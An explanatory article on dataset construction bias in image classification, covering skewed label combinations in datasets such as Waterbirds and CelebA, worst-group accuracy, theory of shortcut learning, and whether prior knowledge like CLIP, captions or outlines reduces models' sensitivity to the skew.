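# Dataset construction bias in computer vision, and whether prior knowledge makes models less sensitive to it

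## How image datasets acquire skewed label combinations

Dataset construction bias in computer vision is a skew in how often labels occur together in an image dataset, caused by how people chose, took or annotated the images. A dataset may contain many photographs of blond women but few of blond men, or many of people riding horses but none of people riding elephants. Models trained on such a dataset tend to fail more often on the combinations that are rare or missing. Some remedies give the model prior knowledge, meaning any information beyond the labelled training images for the task, such as word meanings, captions, textbooks, logical rules, or instructions on where in the image to look. Whether this knowledge makes a model less sensitive to the skew depends on the kind of knowledge and the kind of skew.

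### Labels and their combinations

Each image in a labelled dataset has one or more labels, such as the species of a bird or the type of scene behind it. A classifier is a model that takes an image and returns a label. Standard training adjusts the model's parameters to lower its average error over the labelled images, and the developer then measures its accuracy on test images not used in training.

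Consider a small dataset with two labels per image. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a collection called Waterbirds to study how far models rely on backgrounds. *ExMap* (2024) lists the number of training images in each combination:

| | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
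| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |
| Total | 3,554 | 1,241 | 4,795 |

The totals at the edges of the table are the marginal distributions: 77% of the birds are landbirds, and 74% of the backgrounds are land. The four inner cells are the joint label distribution, which records how often each combination occurs. The skew is visible only in the joint distribution. If bird type and background were independent, the same totals would put about 825 waterbirds on land, but the dataset has 56. For the same reason, balancing the classes does not remove the skew. A dataset could have equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds, and equal numbers of land and water scenes, with every waterbird on water.

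Background here is a spurious attribute, a label that correlates with the target label in training but does not determine it. A model that uses the background to predict the bird type is taking a shortcut. The rule "water means waterbird, land means landbird" is correct for 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. On test images where half of each bird type appears on each background, the same rule is correct half the time and misclassifies every waterbird on land. When an inner cell of such a table is zero but its row and column totals are not, that cell is an unseen combination, meaning that the training set contains both labels but never in the same image.

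### Where the skew comes from

Some skewed label combinations reflect the world itself. Ducks often appear with water in images because they spend much of their time on it. *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* (Kafle, Shrestha and Kanan, 2019) counts such natural regularities among the main sources of bias, along with the habits of annotators and photographers. It is hard to tell how much of a given skew is natural. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) points out that properly measuring a dataset's bias would mean comparing it with the visual world, which would require another dataset that might have biases of its own.

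The way images are selected also skews a dataset. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024) traces differences among three very large datasets to where their images came from. YFCC takes its images from the photo-sharing site Flickr with little filtering, and has more outdoor scenes and people doing things together. CC and DataComp draw on web pages in general, and have more products, logos and other digital graphics. DataComp's makers also kept images whose content resembled ImageNet, an older dataset of labelled object photographs, and Zeng and colleagues suspect that this is why DataComp has the fewest distinct objects per image. If they are right, a filter built from an older dataset can pass that dataset's skew on to a new one. Skewed label combinations can also arise without anyone intending them. If a site's dog pictures are mostly holiday snapshots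 and its vase pictures are mostly advertisements, dogs will tend to appear with grass and vases with white backgrounds.

Capture bias is skew that comes from how pictures are taken. Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues define it to include both the device and the collector's preferences for viewpoint and lighting. Torralba and Efros found clear cases in cars cropped from five datasets. Caltech-101 had mostly side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, and in LabelMe small objects often hid part of the car. In the terms of the table above, each dataset paired the label "car" with its own set of viewpoints and surroundings.

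Annotators also contribute to the skew, since one writes "grass" where another writes "lawn", and a single name can cover objects that look quite different. A dataset also defines what does *not* count as a car through its negative examples. When Torralba and Efros kept each dataset's own cars and people as positives but drew the negatives from a pool of six datasets, detection performance for three popular datasets fell by about 20%.

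Captions add another kind of skew, called reporting bias, because people mention what seems worth mentioning. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) gives the example that people will describe a motor scooter as yellow but rarely a banana, since bananas usually are. To measure the effect, Misra and colleagues compared captions with a separate record of the objects present for 73 kinds of object in MS COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. Captions mentioned the most neglected object only about half as often as it appeared. A model that learns from captions alone therefore learns what is in the picture mixed with what people choose to say about it.

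Collecting more data does not remove this skew. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, searched LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, for words that express position, number, negation and time, and checked samples by hand to discard false hits such as "right of way". They estimate that 0.1% of captions state a spatial relation visible in the image, 1.7% a count, 0.1% a negation and 0.2% a relation in time. By comparison, the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2%. They argue that a caption writer who sees a cat and a dog has no reason to add that the cat is on the left, however many captions one collects. More demanding instructions do change what people write. Under those used for two later datasets, annotators wrote two to three times as many counts and spatial relations for the same COCO images.

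Some gaps in the captions do more harm than others. Kamath and colleagues note that "green banana" is a more likely phrase in text than "yellow banana", yet image-text models handle banana colours well. A colour looks much the same from one object to the next, so a model can learn it from other objects. Scenes described as "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike, so examples of one do little to help a model learn the other.

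Ordinary testing hides most of these skews. Kafle and colleagues observe that developers usually collect training and test images in the same way, so a shortcut that works on the training images also works on the test images. Models can also exaggerate these skews. In a visual question-answering dataset whose makers deliberately gave the test set different answer frequencies from the training set, a leading model of the time predicted the common training answers even more often than they appeared in the training data.

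### The "name that dataset" test

Torralba and Efros tested whether a classifier could tell image datasets apart. They sampled 1,000 training images from each of twelve datasets and trained the classifier to identify which dataset an image came from. If all twelve were fair samples of the same visual world, it could do no better than chance, about 8%, but its accuracy was 39%. On cropped images of cars, which showed little of the surrounding scene, accuracy was 61%, against a chance level of 20%.

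They also measured how these differences affect performance by training car classifiers on each of six datasets. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when the true cars rank above everything else. The mean was 53.4 when classifiers were tested on their own dataset and 27.5 when they were tested on the others. However, a classifier for people trained on ImageNet scored only 20.7 there and averaged 33.9 on the other datasets, since two of them were much easier. Datasets differ in both difficulty and bias, and the two effects cannot be separated using these figures.

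Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the naming test on YFCC, CC and DataComp, which are far larger and, one might expect, more varied. After training on a million images from each, a modern network identified the source of new images with 84.7% accuracy, where chance is 33.3%. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images without a time limit, averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He drew three sets at random from a single dataset. Networks could memorise which training image belonged to which set, but their accuracy on new images stayed at chance, so the networks in the main test had learned real regularities in the three datasets. Liu and He argued that these regularities went beyond traces of file compression or colour processing, because accuracy was still 78.1% under heavy blur and 68.4% when the images were shrunk to 32 by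 32 pixels.

Zeng and colleagues then removed most of the visual detail from the images and trained a new network on each reduced version. Their baseline on the original images, after a shorter training run, was 82.0%. Object outlines alone gave 73.2%, labelled boxes marking each object's position gave 61.9%, and a one-sentence machine-written caption without the image gave 63.8%. Even the image's average colour alone gave 48.5%, partly because YFCC pictures are darker.

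But much of the reported accuracy may have little to do with what the pictures show. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) noticed that the three datasets differ in the original size of their images, and that shrinking an image to a standard size leaves faint traces that depend on its original size. They generated meaningless textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, and fed them to networks that had learned to name an image's dataset. The networks assigned between 75% and 83% of the textures to DataComp. Networks trained only on the distortion that resizing introduces reached 88% or 89% accuracy, higher than on the images themselves.

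They also grouped images by content, using features from a network trained without labels, and measured how well the groups matched the datasets. The match was 47%, not far above chance. They conclude that the datasets differ in content much less than the naming test suggests. The naming test's 84.7% does seem too high as a measure of content differences, but 47% is probably too low. Automatic grouping follows the largest differences among pictures, so it can miss a smaller but consistent lean in a dataset. The caption result is also hard to explain by image size, because a sentence such as "a dog on a beach" contains no traces of resizing. The true difference in content therefore lies somewhere between the two estimates.

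A more basic limit is that the test can't show whether datasets differ in their label combinations. It shows only that they differ, which they could do in image size alone while having identical joint label distributions. Measuring how a skewed joint distribution affects a model requires a dataset in which the proportion of each label combination is known.

### Waterbirds, CelebA and worst-group accuracy

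Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs in an existing collection and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They used oceans and lakes as water backgrounds, and bamboo and broadleaf forests as land backgrounds. In the training set, they placed 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land, with the rest on the opposite background. In the test set, they split each bird type evenly between land and water.

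Their other image test uses CelebA, a dataset of real celebrity photographs. The target label is hair colour, blond or dark, and the spurious attribute is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, under 1%, show blond men. Nobody set these proportions by hand, so CelebA is closer to how skew arises in practice, while Waterbirds gives more control. Both remain standard benchmarks, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) still uses them.

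A group is the set of all images that share one combination of target label and spurious attribute, so each dataset has four. Write a₁ to a₄ for a model's accuracy on the four groups and w₁ to w₄ for the share of each group in the test data. Overall accuracy is then

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄.

Overall accuracy is called in-distribution accuracy when the group shares match those in training, and out-of-distribution accuracy when they don't. The difference between these accuracies measures how much the model depends on the training proportions. Worst-group accuracy is the smallest of a₁ to a₄. An average can't fall below its smallest term, so worst-group accuracy is also the lowest overall accuracy the model could get under any mixture of the same four groups.

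*Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports all three quantities for standard training, in per cent:

| | Training proportions | Groups weighted equally | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.1 | 88.1 | 70.7 |
| CelebA | 95.3 | 81.2 | 44.9 |

The gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is about 10 points on Waterbirds and 14 on CelebA when all groups are weighted equally. Accuracy on the worst group is far lower than either average, and at 44.9% it is below the 50% expected from random guessing on a task with two possible answers.

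Sagawa and colleagues found a similar pattern, with worst-group test accuracies of 60.0% and 41.1%, even though their networks classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly in every group. The networks had fitted the 56 waterbirds on land, but what they learned from those images did not carry over to new ones.

The worst-group figures in the table have a spread of 3.3 points for Waterbirds and 5.3 for CelebA, so a gain of two or three points is weak evidence that a method is better. The Waterbirds validation set, which developers use to choose settings, has the same even division of backgrounds as the test set, and Sagawa and colleagues warn that choosing settings would be harder with a skewed one. Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups someone has defined. When the 2025 benchmark study changed which species made up the rare Waterbirds group, the worst-group accuracy of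 most existing methods dropped noticeably, although the four groups were nominally the same. The study also used a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels, because the original contains some errors.

### CLIP and the forms of prior knowledge

Many attempts to bring in outside knowledge use CLIP, a method that OpenAI introduced in 2021, or models made with it. CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and its text encoder turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Training adjusts both encoders on batches of captioned web images so that each image's numbers lie close to those of its own caption and far from those of the other captions in the batch. To classify an image, one writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird", and picks the class whose sentence has the numbers closest to the image's. Saleknia and Sabokrou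 sorted pictures into themes this way, using nine short prompts such as "product photograph" and "natural view". This is called zero-shot classification because the model gets no training on the task itself, but its original training data may well include similar pictures, with captions that carry the reporting bias described above.

Prior knowledge can also take more direct forms. Sagawa and colleagues gave the training algorithm each image's group and had it lower the error of the worst group instead of the average error. In their main comparison, this raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA, but someone had to identify the spurious attribute in advance and label it in every training image. Other methods require less information or a different kind. A semantic prior scores the plausibility of a combination of labels without using the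 image, for instance from word meanings, so "person riding elephant" can get a reasonable score even if no training image shows it. Language supervision trains an image model against text, such as captions, class descriptions or passages from medical textbooks, instead of or alongside class labels. Developers can also mark or describe the part of the image that matters and penalise a model for using the rest. They can write logical rules that a set of predictions must satisfy, or start from a large model already trained on images and text together and rely on what it has learned.

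## What theory says about training on a skewed joint distribution

When an image is ambiguous, the best guess about its label depends on how often each combination of labels occurs. A classifier that is right about its training data can therefore be wrong about test data where those combinations occur in different proportions. Bayes' rule gives the exact size of this effect, but in practice networks rely on shortcuts more than the rule requires.

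### Correcting for different label frequencies

Write x for an image, y for the target label (the bird type) and a for the spurious attribute (the background). The joint label distribution is p_train(y,a) in the training data and p_test(y,a) in the test data. Assume that images of a given combination look alike in both, so that waterbirds on land may become more common but do not change in appearance. The same distribution p(x|y,a) then describes the images of each combination in training and test, and Bayes' rule gives

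p_train(y,a|x) ∝ p(x|y,a) · p_train(y,a)

p_test(y,a|x) ∝ p(x|y,a) · p_test(y,a).

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling, so that the probabilities of all combinations sum to one. Dividing the test line by the training line removes p(x|y,a), which is very hard to estimate for photographs, and leaves

p_test(y,a|x) ∝ p_train(y,a|x) · p_test(y,a) / p_train(y,a).

A classifier trained to predict both labels estimates the first term on the right, and counting the training images gives p_train(y,a), so only the test frequencies are still unknown.

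Suppose a training set has equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, with 95% of each on their usual background. A new photograph clearly shows a land background. The bird's appearance favours "waterbird" 4 to 1, meaning that waterbirds look like this four times as often as landbirds do.

| | Training proportions | Balanced test |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images with a waterbird on land | 2.5% | 25% |
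| Share of images with a landbird on land | 47.5% | 25% |
| Odds of a waterbird, given only the land background | 1 to 19 | 1 to 1 |
| Odds after including the bird's appearance | 4 to 19 | 4 to 1 |
| Probability of a waterbird | 17% | 80% |

The formula converts one column to the other. It multiplies the probability of a waterbird on land by 0.25/0.025, or 10, and the probability of a landbird on land by 0.25/0.475, or about 0.53. This changes the ratio of waterbird to landbird from 17:83 to 80:20.

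"Landbird" is the correct answer for the training data, where 83% of images like this one show landbirds. On the balanced test, the same answer is wrong four times out of five. The real Waterbirds counts are more skewed, with 56 waterbirds and 3,498 landbirds on land backgrounds. Under those counts, this bird would have only a 6% chance of being a waterbird.

More training on the same data can't remove this error, because the classifier is already doing what its training rewards. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for a regression model, that relying on a spurious feature can lower the error on in-distribution test data. A developer who picks the model with the best in-distribution accuracy may therefore pick one that relies on a spurious feature.

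Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) turned the formula into a working method in *Beyond Invariance*. They trained a classifier to predict both labels, then calibrated it so that predictions made with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time. Without calibration, the formula would multiply the wrong probabilities. They estimated the test frequencies from unlabelled test images. The procedure starts with the training frequencies, applies the formula to each image, averages the resulting probabilities to get new frequencies, and repeats.

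The adjusted model was tested on handwritten digits whose colour was correlated with the label in training. An ordinary model became steadily worse as this correlation moved away from its training value, while models built to ignore colour performed about equally well at every value. The adjusted model matched them when colour carried no information and did better everywhere else, because it could use colour in whichever direction it was correlated with the label in the test data. The adjustment raised average accuracy from 93.2% to 95.2% on Waterbirds but lowered it from 88.0% to 85.0% on a set of online comments. The largest group of comments made up an even larger share of the test data than of the training data, which favoured the ordinary model.

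The method depends on the assumption that images of each combination look alike in training and test. If the waterbirds on land belong to different species in the test set, or a different camera took the pictures, the formula corrects for the change in frequencies but not for the change in the images. Sun and colleagues point out that the assumption becomes more plausible as one labels more of the attributes that affect an image. But each added attribute multiplies the number of combinations, and some will have few images or none.

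### Rare combinations and absent ones

For a rare combination, the formula still works in principle. One can apply it to a trained classifier's outputs, or weight each training image by p_test(y,a)/p_train(y,a) so that the classifier learns the test probabilities directly. If the target is a test set with equal shares of each combination, each waterbird on land in Waterbirds would count as much as 62 landbirds on land. The estimate targets the correct probabilities but is noisy, because everything the model learns about that group comes from 56 images.

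If a combination is absent from the training data, p_train(y,a) is zero. A classifier that has learned this data also gives the combination a probability of zero, so the formula multiplies zero by a number divided by zero, which is undefined. Weighting the training images can't help either, because none of them show the combination.

Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026), in *Relational Structural Causal Models*, prove a related limit for scenes made up of objects and the relations between them. For any model of how such scenes arise, another agrees with it on every combination of objects in the data but disagrees on a new one. In their traffic example, a car brakes if any signal controlling it tells pedestrians to walk, although 20% of the time the driver does the opposite. In a rival model, the 20% exception is the same, but the car brakes if an odd number of its signals show "walk". The models agree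 when no car has more than one signal, so no amount of data from such cases can show which is right. When two signals both show "walk" and nobody is crossing, the car brakes 80% of the time in the original model and 20% in the rival.

Predicting an absent combination therefore takes an assumption about how the labels combine. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, assume that each label makes its own separate contribution to the image:

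log p(x|y,a) = −E₁(x,y) − E₂(x,a) − log Z(y,a).

Here E₁ is low when the image fits the bird type, E₂ is low when it fits the background, and Z is a constant for each combination that makes the probabilities sum to one. Either term can be as complicated as one likes, but no term lets the look of the bird depend on the background. Suppose now that waterbirds on land are absent. Their combined score, E₁(x, waterbird) + E₂(x, land), follows from the three groups that remain:

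(landbird on land) − (landbird on water) + (waterbird on water).

The landbird terms cancel, and so do the water terms. Only the constant Z is still missing, and the method can estimate its effect from the training images.

By the same arithmetic, a model can handle an absent combination only if it is a sum of observed ones, with positive or negative weights that add up to one, as in +1 −1 +1. Mahajan and colleagues prove that their method gives the correct test probabilities for such combinations, provided that the additive assumption holds, images of each combination look alike in training and test, the classifier has learned its training probabilities exactly, and the test frequencies are correct. They also prove that no method can handle other combinations using the additive assumption alone. For example, if a training set has only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, no such sum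 gives a waterbird on land. The images cannot show whether the labels refer to the birds or the backgrounds, so that information has to come from another source.

With many labels, a small share of the combinations can be enough to reach all of them. For m attributes with d possible values each, about 2c(md + d log d) randomly chosen combinations are enough with a probability above 1 − 1/c, if d is large enough. Three attributes with 100 values each can form a million combinations, and the formula gives about 15,000 for a 90% chance of reaching them all.

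To test the method, they removed one group at a time from the training and validation data and kept all four groups in the test set. Averaged over the four removals, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 43.0% for ordinary training, 42.3% for training that targets the worst group, and 78.7% for their method. On CelebA, the figures were 39.0%, 67.8% and 81.8%. When they did not recalculate the constant for the absent group, their method's accuracy fell to 55.7% on Waterbirds and 58.9% on CelebA, so correcting the label frequencies alone was not enough.

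The evidence for the additive assumption is stronger on CelebA than on Waterbirds, because a simpler frequency-correction method reached only 57.4% on CelebA but 75.5% on Waterbirds. All the methods started from pretrained networks, so some of the ability to recognise the absent group may have come from pretraining.

A similar condition applies to the numbers that a network computes from an image. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) proves that if these numbers are a sum of one part per label, then seeing each label value in two combinations is enough to recover all the other combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove a converse in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. A network trained in the standard way can handle unseen combinations reliably only if its numbers have this additive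 form, with the parts for different labels at right angles to each other. They found this form only partly in CLIP and in DINO, a model trained on images without text, and networks that were closer to it did better on unseen combinations.

### Why networks rely on shortcuts more than they should

Under Bayes' rule, the background matters only when the bird is unclear. If the bird's appearance in the earlier example favoured "waterbird" by 100 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, the probability of "waterbird" on a land background would be 84% even at the training frequencies. A classifier that followed the rule would therefore get most birds right on either background when they were clearly visible. Networks often do worse, partly because they learn simple features first.

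LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can favor a shortcut even when an ideal classifier would ignore it. Each example is a list of d numbers, all either +1 or −1. The label depends only on whether the first two numbers differ, so together they determine it exactly, but neither is informative on its own. The third number is the shortcut, which matches the label in most examples, and the rest are random.

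A small network trained by the usual method nevertheless learns the third number first, and exponentially fast. Once it classifies the majority of examples with confidence, they produce little error, so the weights change slowly and the network makes little progress on the correct rule. As d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the examples where the shortcut works and 0% on the others. This happens even with roughly enough data for the same network to learn the correct rule if there were no shortcut.

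The proof requires the share of minority examples to shrink towards zero as d grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when the share stays fixed, the network eventually learns the correct rule but also keeps the shortcut. The theorem therefore applies better to datasets where a combination is almost absent than to Waterbirds, where 5% of the images go against the shortcut.

Both the strength of the shortcut feature and its reliability affect which feature a network learns first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for a simplified network. If the shortcut agrees with the label in a share α of the training images, the network learns it first when

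(strength of the shortcut feature) × (2α − 1) > (strength of the true feature).

At α = 95%, the shortcut feature has to be only about 11% stronger than the true one. At α = 50%, the left side is zero and the shortcut has no advantage.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain how the amount of data changes this preference. They treat learning as finding the shortest complete description of the training labels. The description has two parts: the rule itself, and the information needed to correct the rule's mistakes. The cost of the rule is fixed, while the cost of corrections grows with the number of images. A complex rule therefore pays off only when the number of images exceeds

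(extra bits to describe the complex rule) / (bits it saves per image).

For example, a background rule that is right 95% of the time leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty per label. If a perfect rule based on the bird took 1,000 more bits to describe, it would give a shorter total description of the rule and labels only after about 3,500 images. If the background rule were right 99% of the time, the threshold would be about 12,400 images.

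Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of coloured digits, each with a small watermark at the edge. They trained networks on datasets of different sizes and found the sizes at which the networks switched from one feature to another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. More data did not always help, because with enough of it the networks switched from the digit's shape to the watermarks. The watermarks were harder to learn but predicted the training labels better, and they would mislead a model wherever they changed. The theory also suggests why pretraining may help: a network that can already recognise bird shapes needs fewer additional bits to use them. The test images were artificial, with cleanly separate features, and the team expects real tasks to produce more gradual mixtures.

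### Large models and memorised exceptions

A second cause appears in models with enough parameters to fit every training image. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of many sizes while weighting the groups equally. On CelebA, the smallest network reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%, while networks large enough to fit all the training images fell below 40%. On Waterbirds, the best small model reached 73.4%, and no model that fit all the training images exceeded 57.6%. Average accuracy improved with size on both datasets.

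"An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations" argues that a model tends to rely on a spurious feature when doing so leaves it fewer images to memorise. A model that fits every training image has to memorise the ones its rule gets wrong. On Waterbirds, a rule based on the background gets 240 training images wrong, while a rule based on the bird gets wrong the images that show the bird poorly. Memorising an image requires extra weight, and training tends to find the solution with the smallest weights. If more than 240 images show the bird poorly, the model therefore tends to use the background.

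In simulations, increasing model size hurt worst-group accuracy only when the majority groups were large enough and the shortcut was clear enough compared with the true feature. For a linear model, there is also a proof that worst-group accuracy can be at most one third when the model is very large and above three quarters when it is small. The proof assumes that at least 99.95% of the training examples follow the shortcut, a much stronger skew than in Waterbirds.

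This also explains why weighting can fail. Once a model fits every image, the rare images produce almost no error, so giving them more weight changes little. In the linear case, weighted and unweighted training end up at the same classifier. Discarding images worked better. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the CelebA training set, and a large network trained on that subset reached 84.9% worst-group accuracy. With so few majority images left, relying on the true feature no longer requires more memorising than relying on the shortcut.

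*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looked for these memorised exceptions inside a network trained on Waterbirds. Switching off up to three of the network's most influential units changed training accuracy by at most 2.15 percentage points in the majority groups and by up to 11.96 points in the minority groups, while test accuracy stayed fairly stable. This is what we would expect if a few units stored individual minority images. But the support for that explanation is modest, because the largest change amounts to only 22 of the 184 landbirds on water, and the network classified fewer than half of that group correctly to begin with.

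In a later paper, *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) used ordinary training without group weights and found no case where larger models did worse on the worst group. On Waterbirds, replacing a small pretrained network with a much larger one cut the worst-group error by about 18%. Larger networks trained from scratch did not show this gain, which suggests that pretraining matters more than size.

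LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that the benefit of model size also depends on how the classes are balanced. Larger pretrained models generally had better worst-group accuracy with a suitable balancing method, but the same or worse accuracy with an unsuitable method or none. Which method is suitable depends on the dataset. On CelebA, showing the rarer class more often worked at first, but worst-group accuracy collapsed as training went on, probably because the network memorised the few blond men. Discarding images from the larger class avoided this collapse. On Waterbirds, where the larger class is landbirds, discarding images lowered worst-group accuracy because it removed many of the scarce images of landbirds on water.

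Menon, Rawat and Kumar, in *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation*, showed that one can often repair a large model after training. They either retrained only its last layer, for example on balanced data, or adjusted the decision threshold separately for each value of the spurious attribute. With these corrections, larger models could again do better on the worst group. The networks must therefore have learned useful features of the true label but combined them badly in the final step. Retraining the last layer would help little in the extreme case that LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed, where the network barely learns the true feature.

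### Three ways that knowledge could help

The training images alone do not show which relationships between labels will change. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) makes the general point that robustness to spurious correlations requires additional knowledge. The analysis above suggests three uses for this knowledge.

One use of prior knowledge is to correct the label frequencies that the model assumes. Someone may know how common each combination will be after deployment, or may be able to label the spurious attribute so that developers can weight or discard images. This should work when the rare combinations have enough images and the network has learned the true feature. It should fail when a combination is absent, when its images look different at test time, or when a large network has already memorised the exceptions. A wrong correction also makes predictions worse. If the test data had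 the training proportions, correcting for a balanced test would give the bird in the example an 80% chance of being a waterbird, when the right figure is 17%.

Prior knowledge can also limit which features the model may rely on, for example by outlining the bird or describing it in words. A classifier that can't use the background has to learn the bird, even if the background is much simpler, so this approach directly addresses the preference for simple features. It doesn't require knowing the test frequencies, but its accuracy in the example stays at 80% even when the background is informative. On data with the training proportions, it is therefore less accurate than a classifier that uses the background.

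It also requires some part of the image to contain the evidence for the target label without being affected by the spurious attribute. Waterbirds comes close, because its makers pasted the birds onto their backgrounds. In CelebA, an outline of the hair would still include its length and style, which often indicate gender. Whoever gives the instruction also has to know the true feature. Logical rules limit a model's answers instead of its inputs, and a model can satisfy them while relying on the wrong concepts.

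Knowledge can also link a rare label to a similar common one. If a model encodes that elephants, like horses, are large animals with broad backs, it can use pictures of people on horses to recognise someone on an elephant. Of the three approaches, this one best suits combinations absent from the training images, because it supplies a structural assumption that the images lack. Captions might also provide such links, since they can name an object and its surroundings in separate words.

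These links fail when things with similar meanings differ in the respect that matters. For example, zebras look much like horses, but people rarely ride them.

### When the knowledge has the same skew

All three approaches assume that the knowledge is more reliable than the training set where the training set is skewed, but knowledge taken from other images or from text may not be. Suppose a developer estimates the test frequencies from web captions, and the captions also place 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The ratio p_test(y,a)/p_train(y,a) is then 1 for every combination, so the bird in the example stays at 17%.

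The result is worse if the developer multiplies the classifier's output by the caption frequencies without first dividing by the training frequencies, because this counts the skew twice. The odds of a waterbird on land fall from 4:19 (about 17%) to 4:361 (about 1%). Combining a semantic prior with a trained model can cause the same error whenever both reflect the same habits of photographers and writers.

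Limiting the features a classifier can use can go wrong in the same way if another model selects the image regions. A model that recognises waterbirds partly by the surrounding water may mark the water as relevant, and a classifier trained to rely on the marked regions will be explicitly taught the shortcut. Links between labels can also mislead when they come from word statistics, which may place "duck" close to "pond" because the words often occur together, even though ducks and ponds look nothing alike. Pretraining makes some features easier to use, but these may include features of backgrounds as well as of birds.

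The effect of prior knowledge on a model's sensitivity to this skew depends on whether the source of that knowledge is influenced by how often the labels occur together. A person who outlines a duck in a photograph needs to see where the duck ends, and would draw the same outline regardless of how many other ducks in the dataset are on water.

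## Experiments that vary which label combinations are seen in training

In an ordinary dataset, rare combinations may be hard to classify for reasons other than their rarity. Some of the blond men in CelebA, for example, might have very short hair. To isolate the effect of rarity, researchers choose which combinations a model sees in training, keep other things as constant as they can, and measure its accuracy on those they left out. Most use computer-generated images, because photo collections rarely contain every combination in the proportions an experiment needs.

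### Objects and viewpoints

Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) studied convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a standard type of image classifier, in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*. They asked whether a network could recognise a Ford Thunderbird from the side if it had seen the Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side.

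They rendered 15,000 street scenes with five car models and divided the viewing angles into five ranges, which gives a grid of 25 combinations. They held out one combination from every row and column for testing and trained networks on increasing numbers of the remaining combinations. The number of training images stayed the same, and every car model and angle range appeared equally often. The marginal distributions therefore never changed, so any consistent trend in accuracy had to come from the joint label distribution.

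Accuracy on the unseen combinations rose substantially as the training set included more combinations, even though each then had fewer images. Accuracy on new images of the combinations seen in training fell somewhat, because more varied images are harder to learn. Madan and colleagues found the same pattern with digits of different sizes and positions, and with photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable. They also checked that the gain did not come from training angles being closer to the test angles.

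Two separate networks, one to predict the object and one to predict the viewpoint, did much better on unseen combinations than a single network that predicted both. On combinations seen in training, the single network did as well or slightly better. Doubling the single network's width made little difference, so size alone does not explain the separate networks' advantage.

Madan and colleagues attribute the difference to specialised units inside the network. A unit that helps recognise Thunderbirds should respond more to Thunderbirds than to other cars, and about equally from every angle. They scored these two properties as

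selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

invariance = 1 − (highest response − lowest response),

where a is the unit's average response to its preferred car, b is its average response to the others, and the highest and lowest responses are those to the preferred car across all angles. Responses run from 0 to 1, and the overall score is the square root of the product. A unit that responds fully to Thunderbirds from the front, and to nothing else, has a selectivity of 1 but an invariance of 0, so its overall score is 0. Scores were higher in the separate networks and rose as the training set covered more combinations. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the scores and the accuracy could both follow from something else that changed in training.

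### More combinations or more images

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* uses a similar grid to compare two ways of enlarging a dataset. Two attributes, such as shape and colour, have n values each, and every value appears in exactly k combinations during training. Training then covers nk of the n² combinations, a share of k/n, which is the coverage. With n = 3 and k = 2, the grid looks like this:

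| | Colour 1 | Colour 2 | Colour 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 1 | seen | seen | unseen |
| Shape 2 | unseen | seen | seen |
| Shape 3 | seen | unseen | seen |

Networks trained from scratch on such grids were almost perfect on new images of the seen combinations. Their accuracy at recognising coloured digits fell by about 78% on the unseen combinations. In every dataset, though, accuracy on at least one attribute fell much less, with losses ranging from 3% for shape orientation to 17% for object colour. We would expect this if the networks learned the easier attribute properly and used it as a shortcut to the other.

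The researchers made the training sets four times larger, up to 30,000 images for some datasets and 120,000 for others, but accuracy still fell by 60% to 80% on unseen combinations. However, they ran this test with n = 3 and k = 1, so each shape came in only one colour. More such images cannot separate shape from colour, just as more images of landbirds only on land and waterbirds only on water cannot separate bird type from background. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether more images help when the training combinations already separate the attributes.

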